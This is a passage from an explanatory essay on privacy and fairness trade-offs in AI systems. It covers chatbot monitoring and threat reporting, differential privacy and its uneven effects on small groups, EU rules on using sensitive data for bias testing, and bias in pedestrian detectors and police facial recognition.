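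The nearest comparison is with psychotherapy. Since a California court case in the 1970s, many American states have required therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states and years, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients with violent thoughts stop mentioning them, or because therapists avoid such patients. It is a single study, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but it is evidence against the assumption that reporting more threats must save lives.

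Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, cited a survey in which three-quarters of Canadian respondents said they were less willing to share personal information with organisations than five years earlier. The survey did not cover chatbots or seeking help, and people often share more than they say they will.

Telling users about monitoring may make any such effect stronger. Privacy regulators announced in May 2026 that OpenAI would tell users within three months that their chats may be reviewed, and advise them not to share sensitive information, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM. Users deserve to know this, but a suicidal teenager who reads the notice may decide to tell nobody. That would be a harm of the monitoring, even if it first appears when the company discloses it.

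### Learning from chats without reading them

Companies monitor conversations to learn how people use or misuse the system in general, and to find particular people who are in danger or dangerous. Technical methods have greatly reduced how much privacy people lose to the first kind of monitoring, but have done much less for the second.

Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, serves the first purpose. It works in four steps:

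1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few different users.
4. A model checks the summaries for private information before analysts see them.

An analyst using Clio might learn that many users want help with tax forms without seeing anybody's income. Anthropic also used Clio to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The abuse was apparent only from the pattern across accounts, not from any single conversation.

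Clio's privacy protection is limited. It hides individuals from the analyst, but the company still holds the conversations and can find the accounts behind a group. A summary can also reveal a secret that a group shares, for example if fifty employees of one firm ask about the same unannounced layoffs. The protection also depends on models following instructions to leave details out, which usually happens but is not guaranteed.

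Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replace some of that trust with mathematics. They apply differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to a result so that no one person's data can change it much. In its simplest form, the definition compares two collections of chats, D and D′, that differ only in one person's contribution. For every possible set of outputs S, a method M must satisfy

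Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is 0.1, including someone's chats can make any output at most about 1.1 times as likely, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether that person took part. When ε is 3, the factor is about 20 and the guarantee is weak. Practical systems usually allow a small additional probability that the bound fails. The added randomness hides small groups, and some of the misuse that a safety team most wants to notice is new and therefore rare. The guarantee covers only the published results, since the original chats remain on the company's servers.

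Neither method can identify one user who is planning an attack, because both exist to make single users invisible.

Another approach is to check messages on the user's own device. A phone could scan a message and show its owner a warning or a helpline number without telling anyone else. The company would learn nothing, but nobody would call the police. If the phone could also send reports, its owner would lose that privacy. Apple proposed a system of this kind in 2021. Phones would have compared photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them, and Apple could have inspected matching photos only after about 30 matches on one account. Security researchers objected that governments could demand the same search for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. The approach suits chatbots even less well, because a check for violent plans would need a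 fallible classifier instead of a list of known images. The largest models also run on company servers, so the conversation leaves the phone anyway.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. Ending a chat need not involve a human reader, but pausing an account requires a record of how many of the user's chats were ended, and that record is itself sensitive. The stricter limits for teenagers depend on estimating users' ages, which raises separate privacy problems.

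When a person has to read a chat, a company can limit what each reader sees. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential, but it does not say exactly what they can see. In a strict system, the first reviewer might get only the flagged passage, with no name. If the passage looks serious, a second reviewer would open the surrounding conversation. Only a few senior staff could look up who the user is, and the system would log each lookup.

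OpenAI already applies a similar rule to parents, who cannot read a linked teenager's chats. In rare cases they may receive an alert about acute distress, containing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

Removing a user's name doesn't fully hide their identity, because people tell chatbots where they work, what illness they have and whom they are angry with. Limiting how much reviewers can read also causes mistakes. A reviewer who sees only one paragraph about a shooting can't tell that it follows forty pages of a novel. Reducing false reports therefore requires reviewers to read more of the conversation.

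### Who invokes privacy, and against whom

In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, the sides have not taken the positions one might expect, which would be for companies to want more monitoring, privacy bodies less, and victims' families as much as possible.

The families and the province say that OpenAI should have broken the user's confidence in June 2025, and they want her chats made public. OpenAI has told the Canadian government that it tries to protect users' privacy while acting when public safety requires it, and it has since made reporting easier. But McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the company argued in court for keeping the records sealed and claimed the same free-speech protection for conversations with AI as for books and video games.

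On 3 December 2026 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the chats on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found the reference vague and noted that no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. She did not have to decide whether it ever could, so users still don't know whether the law protects chats as it protects emails.

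OpenAI may sincerely worry about setting a precedent that would allow its other users' chats to be disclosed in somebody else's lawsuit. But it is also the defendant, and the chats could embarrass it. A company that holds private records can present its own interest in secrecy as its users' interest in privacy. In this case, the privacy commissioner is among those trying to have the records disclosed.

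Privacy regulators have not called for silence about dangerous users either. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's federal privacy commissioner, said in May that companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities was an important and separate question that Parliament might take up. The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government’s ‘lawful access’ bill* (2026) reports that in November he asked for limits on the information that police could obtain under a proposed new court order. The two positions are compatible because a company can warn the police about one user on strong evidence without giving them easier access to everybody else's data.

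Harvey, the British Columbia commissioner, doubts that consent can justify much of what companies do with personal information. He compares a person facing a modern consent form to someone put in a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and controls that may not be connected to anything. Consent is an especially poor basis for reporting violence, because a person planning an attack would not give it and everyone else has to accept the scanning to use the product. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, looks instead to a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A law could at least make the reporting threshold public, rather than leaving it as a private rule that a company can change without saying when.

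## Can unfair results be found without collecting sensitive data?

A hospital that buys the ward tool may want to know whether it misses deteriorating patients more often in one ethnic group than in another. The hospital's records already show which patients deteriorated and which of them the tool flagged, but comparing miss rates also requires knowing or guessing each patient's ethnicity. Comparisons by disability or religion require the same kind of personal information, which European privacy law protects more strictly than almost any other.

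A tool that doesn't use patients' ethnicity can still work worse for some groups, for example if it relies on a fingertip sensor that reads less accurately through dark skin. If the hospital doesn't know which patients belong to which group, it can measure only the tool's average performance across all patients.

### Asking, guessing and encrypting

The simplest approach is to ask patients, but some won't answer, and those who don't may differ from those who do. Suppose 100 patients from a minority deteriorate, and half of them answered the ethnicity question. The tool misses 20% of those who answered and 40% of those who didn't, perhaps because patients who arrive too ill to complete a form also have readings that are harder to interpret. The hospital would record a miss rate of 20% when the true rate is 30%. Collecting more answers from the kind of patients who already answer would not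 correct this.

The hospital could instead use software that guesses ethnicity from names and postcodes. Suppose the tool really misses 40% of minority patients and 20% of the majority. Of the patients the software labels as minority, 70% are, and of those it labels as majority, 95% are. The measured miss rates would be:

- labelled minority: 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 20% = 34%
- labelled majority: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 20% = 21%

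The measured gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 13. Analysts who knew the software's error rate could correct for this if its errors were random, but they seldom are. Names and postcodes predict ethnicity best for people who live among others of the same background, and less well for someone who has taken a spouse's surname or moved to a mixed suburb. If the tool being assessed also performs worst in segregated districts, the estimate could exaggerate the gap instead. Names reveal hardly anything about disability. The hospital would also now hold a guess about the ethnicity of people who never told it, including some who had declined to.

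A trusted third party, such as a statistics office that already holds census answers, could make the comparison for the hospital. The hospital would send a list of patients and outcomes and get back two miss rates. It would not see any patient's ethnicity, but the office would learn who had fallen ill, and patients would have to trust it not to lose or reuse the file.

Encrypted joint computation can produce the same rates without anyone seeing the whole file. In a simple version, patients answer the ethnicity question on a tablet, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The tablet splits each answer into two random numbers that add up to it, such as 738 and −737, and sends one to each of two separate organisations. Neither number alone reveals the answer. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that even the size of a number reveals nothing.) The hospital then gives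 both organisations the codes of the patients the tool missed. Each organisation adds up its numbers for those patients, and the sum of the two totals is the number of missed patients who said yes. The protection fails if the two organisations combine their files, and the method provides no information about the ethnicity of patients who skip the question.

Some tests need no information about real users. An employer can submit the same CV under two names and see whether the score changes, and the developer of a face recogniser can pay consenting volunteers from each group. These tests are cheap, and developers should run them first. They don't help the hospital much, because changing a patient's name won't affect a tool that reads only pulse, blood pressure and blood tests, and testing the tool on volunteers would require some of them to deteriorate.

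### What epsilon costs a group of 20

Even if a calculation is perfectly encrypted, its result can expose someone. If only one patient from a group deteriorated this month, a published count of one missed case reveals that this patient's case was missed. Differential privacy, which Urania applies to summaries of chats, reduces this risk by adding noise to the result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection.

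The usual choice for a count is Laplace noise, whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 patients.

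An error of 1.4 patients hardly matters in a large group, but it matters a great deal in a small one. Suppose the tool missed 400 of 2,000 majority patients and 8 of 20 minority patients:

| | Majority (2,000 patients) | Minority (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Uncertainty from chance alone | 0.9 points | 11 points |
| Added by noise at ε = 1 | 0.07 points | 7 points |
| Added by noise at ε = 0.1 | 0.7 points | 71 points |

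(All the uncertainties are standard deviations, in percentage points.)

At ε = 1, chance is a bigger problem than the noise. A fair tool that missed 20% of patients in every group would miss 8 or more out of 20 about 3% of the time, so a count of 8 would give the hospital some reason to suspect bias, but not proof. The noise weakens this evidence, because the true count might be 6 when the published count is 8, and a fair tool would miss 6 or more about one time in five.

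The last row of the table is more plausible than it looks. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) explain in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, each calculation uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and nobody may run another once the budget is gone. A hospital with a total budget of 1 that runs ten calculations on the same patients' data can use an average of only 0.1 on each.

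### Private training and rare examples

Developers also use differential privacy when they train models, because a model can memorise records from its training data and later reveal them. A neural network learns by making small corrections, called gradients, in response to training examples. The standard private method, DP-SGD, shortens any correction that exceeds a fixed length (clipping) and then adds random noise, so that no single record can change the model much. But a small group has few records, so the group also loses influence on the model.

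Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how private training affects accuracy on rare examples, using images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network still recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, which remained plentiful. A network trained privately at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

Because there were so few 8s, each batch of 256 images contained only two or three. The 8s also required larger corrections. Their gradients averaged about 12 units long early in ordinary training, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping a gradient of length 12 to a length of 1 removes eleven-twelfths of it, while clipping one shorter than 3 removes less than two-thirds. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the damage came from combining it with noise. The same pattern appeared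 in a network trained to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

Later research supports this explanation, but the result isn't universal. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives error bounds for a simplified network and concludes that groups with larger gradients have them clipped more, which leads to higher error rates. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for an under-represented one. On two other datasets, though, the minority did not always lose more accuracy.

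The most careful recent test is by Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. At ε = 5, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six of their datasets and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. They also tested an earlier suggestion that the problem comes from reusing settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for ordinary training. Choosing new settings for private training improved overall accuracy every time but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three datasets. Choosing new settings is still worthwhile, although the search for good ones can itself leak some private information.

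On one of their datasets, a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. The task was to predict whether people had a job, and the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing. Private training didn't significantly widen the gap in accuracy between the groups, but it did widen the gap in the rates of particular errors, such as wrongly predicting that someone was unemployed. Equal accuracy is one of several definitions of fairness, which can conflict. New settings did not improve any of the fairness measures on this dataset.

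Another training method, PATE, may do less harm. Developers train many "teacher" models on separate portions of the data, and a "student" model learns from their noisy votes. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports evidence that PATE's effects differ less between groups than DP-SGD's at a similar level of privacy.

People for whom a model works badly may also get weaker privacy protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimates ε, where a higher value means weaker protection, separately for different groups. In a gender classifier trained on faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, which the dataset labels "Asian", had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest accuracy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) offers a modified method, DP-SGD-S, that narrows such differences in privacy while slightly reducing accuracy.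 It rarely increases the risk to the better-protected groups, but it leaves unfairness in the model's results unchanged.

For language models, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. Google's VaultGemma, a small model with one billion parameters, was trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared it with two ordinary models from the same Gemma series. In one test, each model scored pairs of sentences in which only one sentence contained a stereotype. VaultGemma preferred the stereotype 58% of the time and the ordinary model of the same size 63%, where 50% would be neutral. VaultGemma was not reliably less biased in the text it wrote. The tests of question answering and of predictions about individuals were largely inconclusive because the models mostly performed close to chance.

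Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakens stereotypes by smoothing out the associations a model learns. The same smoothing may also make the model less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including false ones. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. For recent AI topics, an automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. Ramesh and colleagues studied rare facts, not groups of people, but a medical chatbot with this weakness might well be least accurate about conditions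 that mainly affect a small community.

Private training therefore gives developers another reason to compare results between groups, for which they again need to know who belongs to which group.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. According to the notes on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories cover race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can compare error rates for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

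Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data in exceptional cases, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover other AI systems, or organisations that only use a high-risk system, such as a hospital that buys one. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the provision in light of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

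In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to the providers and users of all AI systems and models, and relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle and accepted that undetected bias could be a wider risk to people than the testing. But they feared abuse and wanted lawmakers to restore strict necessity, limit the permission to cases where bias posed a sufficiently serious risk, and give examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify using such data. They also thought the draft was unclear about whether companies would be required to look for bias or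 only permitted to.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the final text and took effect on 27 July 2026. It replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Lawmakers kept the Commission's extension but, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), restored the strict necessity requirement. Their reason for the extension is that harmful bias can also come from organisations that use a system and from systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits or licences. For anyone other than providers of high-risk systems, the permission covers only bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This is most of what the EDPB and EDPS wanted, but lawmakers did not add a separate test of how serious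 the risk is.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art protection, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
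- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties protects people from a trade in data about their ethnicity, but it also makes outside checks harder. Under Article 4a, a company may be unable to give the data to an independent auditor. The hospital could not easily send outcomes to the statistics office instead, because those outcomes are health data, which is also a special category. A bank could do so more easily, because loan decisions are not in a special category. It's also unclear whether the ban covers the random-looking numbers that organisations exchange in an encrypted calculation. The hospital could avoid Article 4a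 by asking for explicit consent, but it would again be missing the patients who don't answer.

Deleting the data works better for a single audit than for a tool that keeps changing, because a software update can bring a bias back and the hospital would then have to collect the data again.

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported from a 2026 conference that the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples. An example showing whether an outside auditor counts as another party would be useful.

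### When the conflict is real

Better methods remove most of the conflict when the group is large and the question is simple. If 2,000 customers from a minority have told their bank their ethnicity, the bank can publish the group's rejection rate at ε = 1 with an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody outside the bank learns much about any one customer, and the noise is far too small to hide a serious bias.

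A group too small to test for unfair results at one hospital may be large enough when many hospitals combine their counts. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same ward tool and each has 20 minority patients who deteriorate. Each hospital counts how many of these patients the tool missed, adds its own random noise at ε = 1 and shares only the noisy count. The noise partly cancels out when the counts are added, leaving a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point in the miss rate for all 1,000 patients. Chance adds about 1.5 points. A 20-point gap in miss rates would be obvious, and the hospitals could reasonably argue that no other party had received any patient's data.

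Pooling fails when the group is small everywhere, as with people who have a rare disability. If only 20 such patients deteriorate nationwide each year, no encryption or statistical method can produce a precise miss rate, and any noise added to protect privacy makes the estimate worse. Investigators could learn more by reading the patients' full records and interviewing them, but that is also the greatest intrusion. The hospital therefore has to weigh privacy against finding bias. The same few patients face both the risk of a biased tool and the loss of privacy from checking it, so they have the strongest claim to be asked.

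The conflict can also return after a successful test, because a noisy count can show that the tool misses too many minority patients but not why. To trace the errors to a fingertip sensor, for example, engineers may have to examine individual cases with ethnicity attached. They can wait until a first test has found a problem, then do this for a sample of patients who agree. This exposes far fewer people than giving engineers everyone's ethnicity from the start.

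Some organisations will claim a conflict between privacy and bias testing where none exists, because they would rather not discover a bias. Article 4a leaves room for this because it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias beyond the duties of high-risk providers, which the same amendment postponed. If a company uses ethnicity data to check for bias, it must record why nothing else would do, but it doesn't have to explain a decision not to check. Safety cases could correct this imbalance if developers had to state in them which groups they did not test and which of the less intrusive methods they tried first.

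## When does a safer system leave some people worse off?

A fall in the total number of deaths can hide a rise in one group's deaths. Suppose driverless cars replace all the human-driven cars in a region, and everyone travels as much as before:

| | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths have fallen by 40%, but a pedestrian's risk has risen by half. The people in the cars get all the benefit, and some pedestrians may never ride in one of them.

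### Positive risk balance

A system has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than whatever it replaces. A German government ethics commission proposed a positive risk balance in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated cars, and the German car industry adopted it as its main test of acceptable safety. The cars in the table easily pass this test.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. One of their reasons is risk transfer, where a system lowers the total risk by moving danger from one group to another. They cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if the total falls. Applying that recommendation means checking every row of the table, whereas the German test uses only the bottom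 row.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer may drive worse than a person would in the same car, while the better brakes more than make up for it. Anyone who could have driven a car with those brakes themselves would then be worse off.

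In a second paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint could require a positive risk balance and another could limit the risk to pedestrians, so that no number of lives saved inside cars could make up for exceeding the pedestrian limit. But almost any change makes some group worse off if the groups considered are small enough, so a rule that protected every conceivable group would block nearly every change. Koopman and Widen's narrower rule forbids a net transfer of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups.

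The argument against waiting is that delay also kills people. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, introducing driverless cars once they are slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In the example above, each year of delay would spare 10 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 50 people in cars. A rule that ignored those 50 people would be hard to defend.

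But a company usually has options besides launching everywhere or waiting. If 30 of the 50 lives saved were on motorways, where hardly anyone walks, the company could start there and save those 30 at once without endangering more pedestrians. RAND's argument against demanding perfection is a good one, but it gives much weaker support for skipping a restriction or repair that would protect the people the system makes worse off.

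The best real-world evidence so far shows no transfer of this kind. Over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 84% fewer involving cyclists. It doesn't break down the pedestrian figure by group. With a 93% reduction, a group could be worse off only if it accounted for less than about 7% of pedestrian injuries with human drivers. That probably rules out an increase for a group as large as women, but not for wheelchair users.

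Even a good safety record for every group may not satisfy the public. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects people to ask, after each dramatic crash, whether a human driver would have done better.

### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

Researchers can test the software that finds pedestrians in camera images for unequal risks before anyone is hurt. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled people by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for the one American dataset. They left out anyone who was mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall.

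On average, the eight detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults, and every one did worse on children. A likely reason is that children take up less of the image, and detectors are worse at finding small objects. During the day, the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women, but at night they missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

On average, the eight detectors showed no significant difference by skin tone. Three had a significant gap, all missing lighter-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found more misses among people with darker skin, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed, while the evidence on age is fairly strong.

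These were research detectors working on single images. A driverless car's cameras capture a child in many frames, and the car often has radar or laser sensors as well, so a 44% miss rate does not mean it would hit 44% of children. The results show developers where to look for problems.

A car that has detected someone must still decide whether to stop. Some developers want general-purpose language models to help with this decision. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They wrote out 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then added a few words about who the pedestrian was. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text did not mention gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman, and 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama 3.1 stopped for paralysed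 pedestrians 95% of the time and for people with any other disability at least 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, showed mostly insignificant differences.

No vehicle was involved, and Qwen-3 may have inferred that a paralysed person wasn't going to step into the road. Still, the wording of a description should not change whether a car stops for someone about to cross. Human drivers aren't a safe model to copy either. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for drivers to let them cross.

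### A police search tool at four settings

British police use facial recognition to identify people after a crime. Officers submit a photograph, perhaps from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million pictures of people the police have detained. The software can return every picture with a similarity score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

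The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police pictures, balanced by ethnicity and gender. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any match was false.

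| Threshold | True match found: Asian | Black | White | False match returned: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80 the software finds the right person about equally often in all three groups, but false matches are over a hundred times as common for Black volunteers as for white ones. The false match rate is highest for Black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 nobody is falsely matched, but the software misses 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of white ones and 2% of Asian ones.

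The setting of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false matches at that setting. But only about eight searches returned a false match there, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The two errors also hurt different people. After a false match, the police may treat somebody in the database as a suspect, usually somebody of the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the submitted photograph. The person in the photograph loses nothing. When the software misses a true match, it may hurt the victim of the crime.

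Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

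That drop is far bigger than expected from the laboratory's test, in which moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. One probable reason is that the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a blurred picture from a shop camera may get a low score even when matched to the right person. Another is that some of the lost leads were false. The published figures don't separate lost true matches from avoided false ones, so they can't be used to work out what the police chiefs most needed to know, which is how many more crimes went unsolved because of the fairer setting.

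The Home Office and the council have refused to say what threshold they use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that when a true match exists, the software finds it in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false match rates differ greatly between groups.

The Home Office relies on trained staff to check each match, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains that the data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before, even though the Court of Appeal had ruled in the 2020 Bridges case that police must check such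 software for bias.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A more accurate face recogniser could make both kinds of error rare for everyone. Another conflict is harder to avoid, because it follows from arithmetic whenever a condition is more common in one group than in another.

Take the hospital ward tool again. Four numbers describe how it performs for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group's patients who really deteriorate.
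- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really deteriorate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of stable patients whom the tool wrongly flags.

Any three of these fix the fourth. In a group of N patients, pN deteriorate, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags and false ones make up the rest, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N stable patients gives the false positive rate:

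FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Stable | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An alarm is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of deteriorating patients in each. Yet a stable patient in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. Equalising the false positive rates would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. For example, if the hospital lowered the false positive rate in group A to 5% and kept the PPV the same, the tool could correctly flag only 100 of the 500 deteriorating patients there. All three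 measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the tool makes no false alarms, or it catches no deteriorating patients.

*Fair by design* recounts the best-known dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. The formula shows why both claims can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups.

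The formula doesn't determine which measure matters most, but the consequences of each error can help us decide. On the ward, a missed patient may die, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so equal miss rates seem more important. For a defendant, a false alarm may mean months in jail. The base rate also needs scrutiny, because if police patrol one district more heavily, they will record more reoffending there. A tool that accurately reflects those records can still be unfair.

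### Levelling down

Two groups can always be made equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, the hospital could raise group B's false positive rate from 5% to 20%, matching group A's, by adding 120 random false alarms to group B's stable patients. Nobody in group A would be any better off, and nurses would waste time on the extra alarms.

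Nobody would do this deliberately, but a rule that rewards small gaps can have the same effect. Two of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested show how:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5% | 26% | 21 points |
| CSP | 38% | 50% | 13 points |

A regulator who compared only the gaps in error rate between groups would choose CSP, even though it misses about twice as many children as Faster RCNN and is less safe for them. Regulators should therefore look at the worst-off group's error rate as well as the gap.

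Raising the police threshold spared people in every group from false matches, and those who had faced the most gained the most, so it was not levelling down. But it did involve a trade-off between those people and the victims of crimes that the software might have helped to solve.

A temporary loss for everyone may sometimes be worth accepting. If a city bars a taxi service until it can carry wheelchair users, other passengers lose the service and wheelchair users gain nothing at first, but the company has a strong reason to build a ramp. This argument holds only if the company can fix the problem and the delay does little harm, so it is more persuasive for a taxi service than for a tool that detects sepsis.

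### Closing a gap with a better target

Some gaps exist because developers trained the system to predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, which its makers used as a stand-in for need. At one teaching hospital, the researchers compared the software's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

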